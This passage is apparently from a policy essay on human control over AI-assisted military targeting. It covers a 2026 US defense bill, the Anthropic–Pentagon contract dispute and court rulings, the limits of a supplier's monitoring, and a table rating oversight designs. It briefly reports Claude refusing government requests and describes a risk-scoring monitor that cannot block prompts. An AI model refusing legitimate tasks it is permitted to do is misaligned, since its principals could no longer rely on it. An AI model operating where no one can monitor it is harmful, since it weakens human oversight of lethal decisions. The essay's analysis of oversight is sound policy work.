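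The bill doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate, but it lists things an inspector could look for. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

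Most of this wording comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Kelly with the provision on keeping humans in authority over lethal force. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced their own bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI in nuclear weapons targeting, a ban the committee's text does not include.

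The defense bill then stalled, according to *Defense Readout*, a mid-November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). A Senate motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Staff from the two armed services committees have since been negotiating a compromise, which could keep, weaken or drop the provisions on AI. At the start of December, members were still trying to add unrelated measures on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

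The bills expire if Congress doesn't finish them by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November and will then control the committees, and Reed is in line to chair the committee whose text he helped write. That makes a similar provision in next year's bill more likely, but the president could veto the bill. Democrats will have about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds required to override a veto.

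A law might not change much by itself. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has responded to some recent defense laws by denying that Congress may limit its power, or by refusing to comply. Congress has no police force to make the Pentagon obey, so the article recommends using money, hearings and, if necessary, impeachment. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill to protest the war with Iran, even though their colleagues had written the human-control provisions.

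### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's answer

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how little a supplier may achieve by writing a human-control rule into its contract.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used special versions of Anthropic's model Claude, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

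Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei in February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. AFPI, a Trump-aligned think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no such power over Amodei. An army also can't plan safely around software that might refuse a task in the middle of a battle.

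Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon is still free to buy another product if a company won't sell its own for one purpose. Anthropic also knows where its own model fails. These positions are compatible up to a point, since the two sides could have parted ways.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let him exclude its products from defense contracts. The courts have disagreed about the two designations:

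- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and not because of anything it had said in public.

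The difference comes partly from the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington majority therefore didn't require proof that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the Washington law also required malicious intent.

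On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The court does not seem to have decided by early December, so the designation it upheld remains in force.

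Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told CNBC on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker. The repost also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Michael said the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management" and "weapons development", which is far broader than the two restrictions in the court record. He may have been thinking of the older terms.

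### What a supplier can see

Even before the dispute, Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions existed only in the contract, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it could not directly see how the military used the model. Software that runs alongside the military version of the model gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software can't block anything. The government first claimed that Anthropic had a back door into the deployed model, but later dropped the claim.

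In the inspection game, Anthropic is a principal with an inspection rate of zero. It could learn of a breach from a journalist or a whistleblower, or if the Pentagon admitted it. Its only real penalty would be to stop supplying the model, and Hegseth had already told the company that he had other suppliers. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's business well beyond defense. Other suppliers will have noticed, and fewer of them are likely to ask for such terms.

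Anthropic does keep some influence, because it can deliver a model already trained to refuse certain requests. The appeals court relied partly on this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had later fixed those problems. But training is a poor way to enforce human control, because a model asked to rank forty buildings by military value can't detect whether a person will examine the list or a program will pass it straight to a weapon.

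A contract could do better by letting outsiders with security clearances read a random sample of the prompts and their risk scores. This would be a form of fixed-rate inspection, and the supplier wouldn't have to see classified material. But the customer would have to agree, and a customer that wants "all lawful uses" has little reason to.

### If the minister does not want the rule kept

The table compares the designs by the causes of the compliance gap they address. The ratings are judgments from the evidence above, not measurements.

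| Design | Costly monitoring | Opposed professional interests | Indifferent principal | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate inspection with planted targets | Strong | Strong if someone punishes breaches | Weak, because she can cut or ignore it | Fairly strong |
| Approval caps and staffing floors | Fairly strong | Moderate | Weak, because she can waive them | Slight |
| Lawyers rated outside the unit | Slight | Moderate | Weak, because she can replace their superiors | Slight |
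| Command responsibility | Moderate | Moderate, if there is a crime | Moderate, if other courts can act | None |
| Credit for justified refusals | None | Strong if someone can verify them | Weak | Moderate |
| Deveraux's principles | Moderate | Slight | Weak | Moderate |
| ARI's five-second minimum | Strong, but for very little time | Slight | Moderate, if Congress enforces it | Slight |
| Senate text on records and incidents | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
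| Supplier's contract terms | None | None | Slight | Slight |

A minister who secretly wants faster strikes can defeat most of these designs without repealing any rules. She appoints the inspectors, signs the waivers, and decides which officers to promote or charge. Fixed-rate inspection, the best design for a minister who wants the rules followed, becomes useless if she ignores the reports. The designs that still work require someone else to hold these powers.

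Foreign and international courts could punish violations, but governments often limit the jurisdiction they accept. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) and has imposed sanctions on the court's officials. Ukraine joined in 2025 but opted out, for seven years, of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own citizens. A commander from a country that joined without such an exception has more to fear from the court, at least if his operators' conduct amounts to a crime.

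Training can also outlast a minister's support. An operator who has learned to look for the software's mistakes can still do so when nobody requires it, as long as there is time. But a minister who sets a pace of one target every ten seconds removes that time, and soldiers can't refuse an order merely because it hurries them.

A legal duty to keep records is the most promising design for this problem. It doesn't require the minister to punish anyone, and she would find it awkward to argue in public that the army shouldn't know why it chose its targets. If the law also required a copy to go to an auditor who works for the legislature, the records would survive even if she lost hers. An officer approving targets would then have to consider who might read the records later as well as who commands him now. American officers already have reason to consider this, because Adam Smith, who is in line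 to chair the House Armed Services Committee in January, has promised more oversight of the Pentagon and a new investigations subcommittee, according to Greenberg Traurig.

The legislature would have to enforce that duty through the budget, for instance by withholding funds for targeting software until it received the copies. The minister could still delay by classifying the files or disputing what counts as a record, as the Pentagon has delayed its report on the school in Minab. Even if an auditor found that nobody had looked at a target, the finding would usually come months after the strike.
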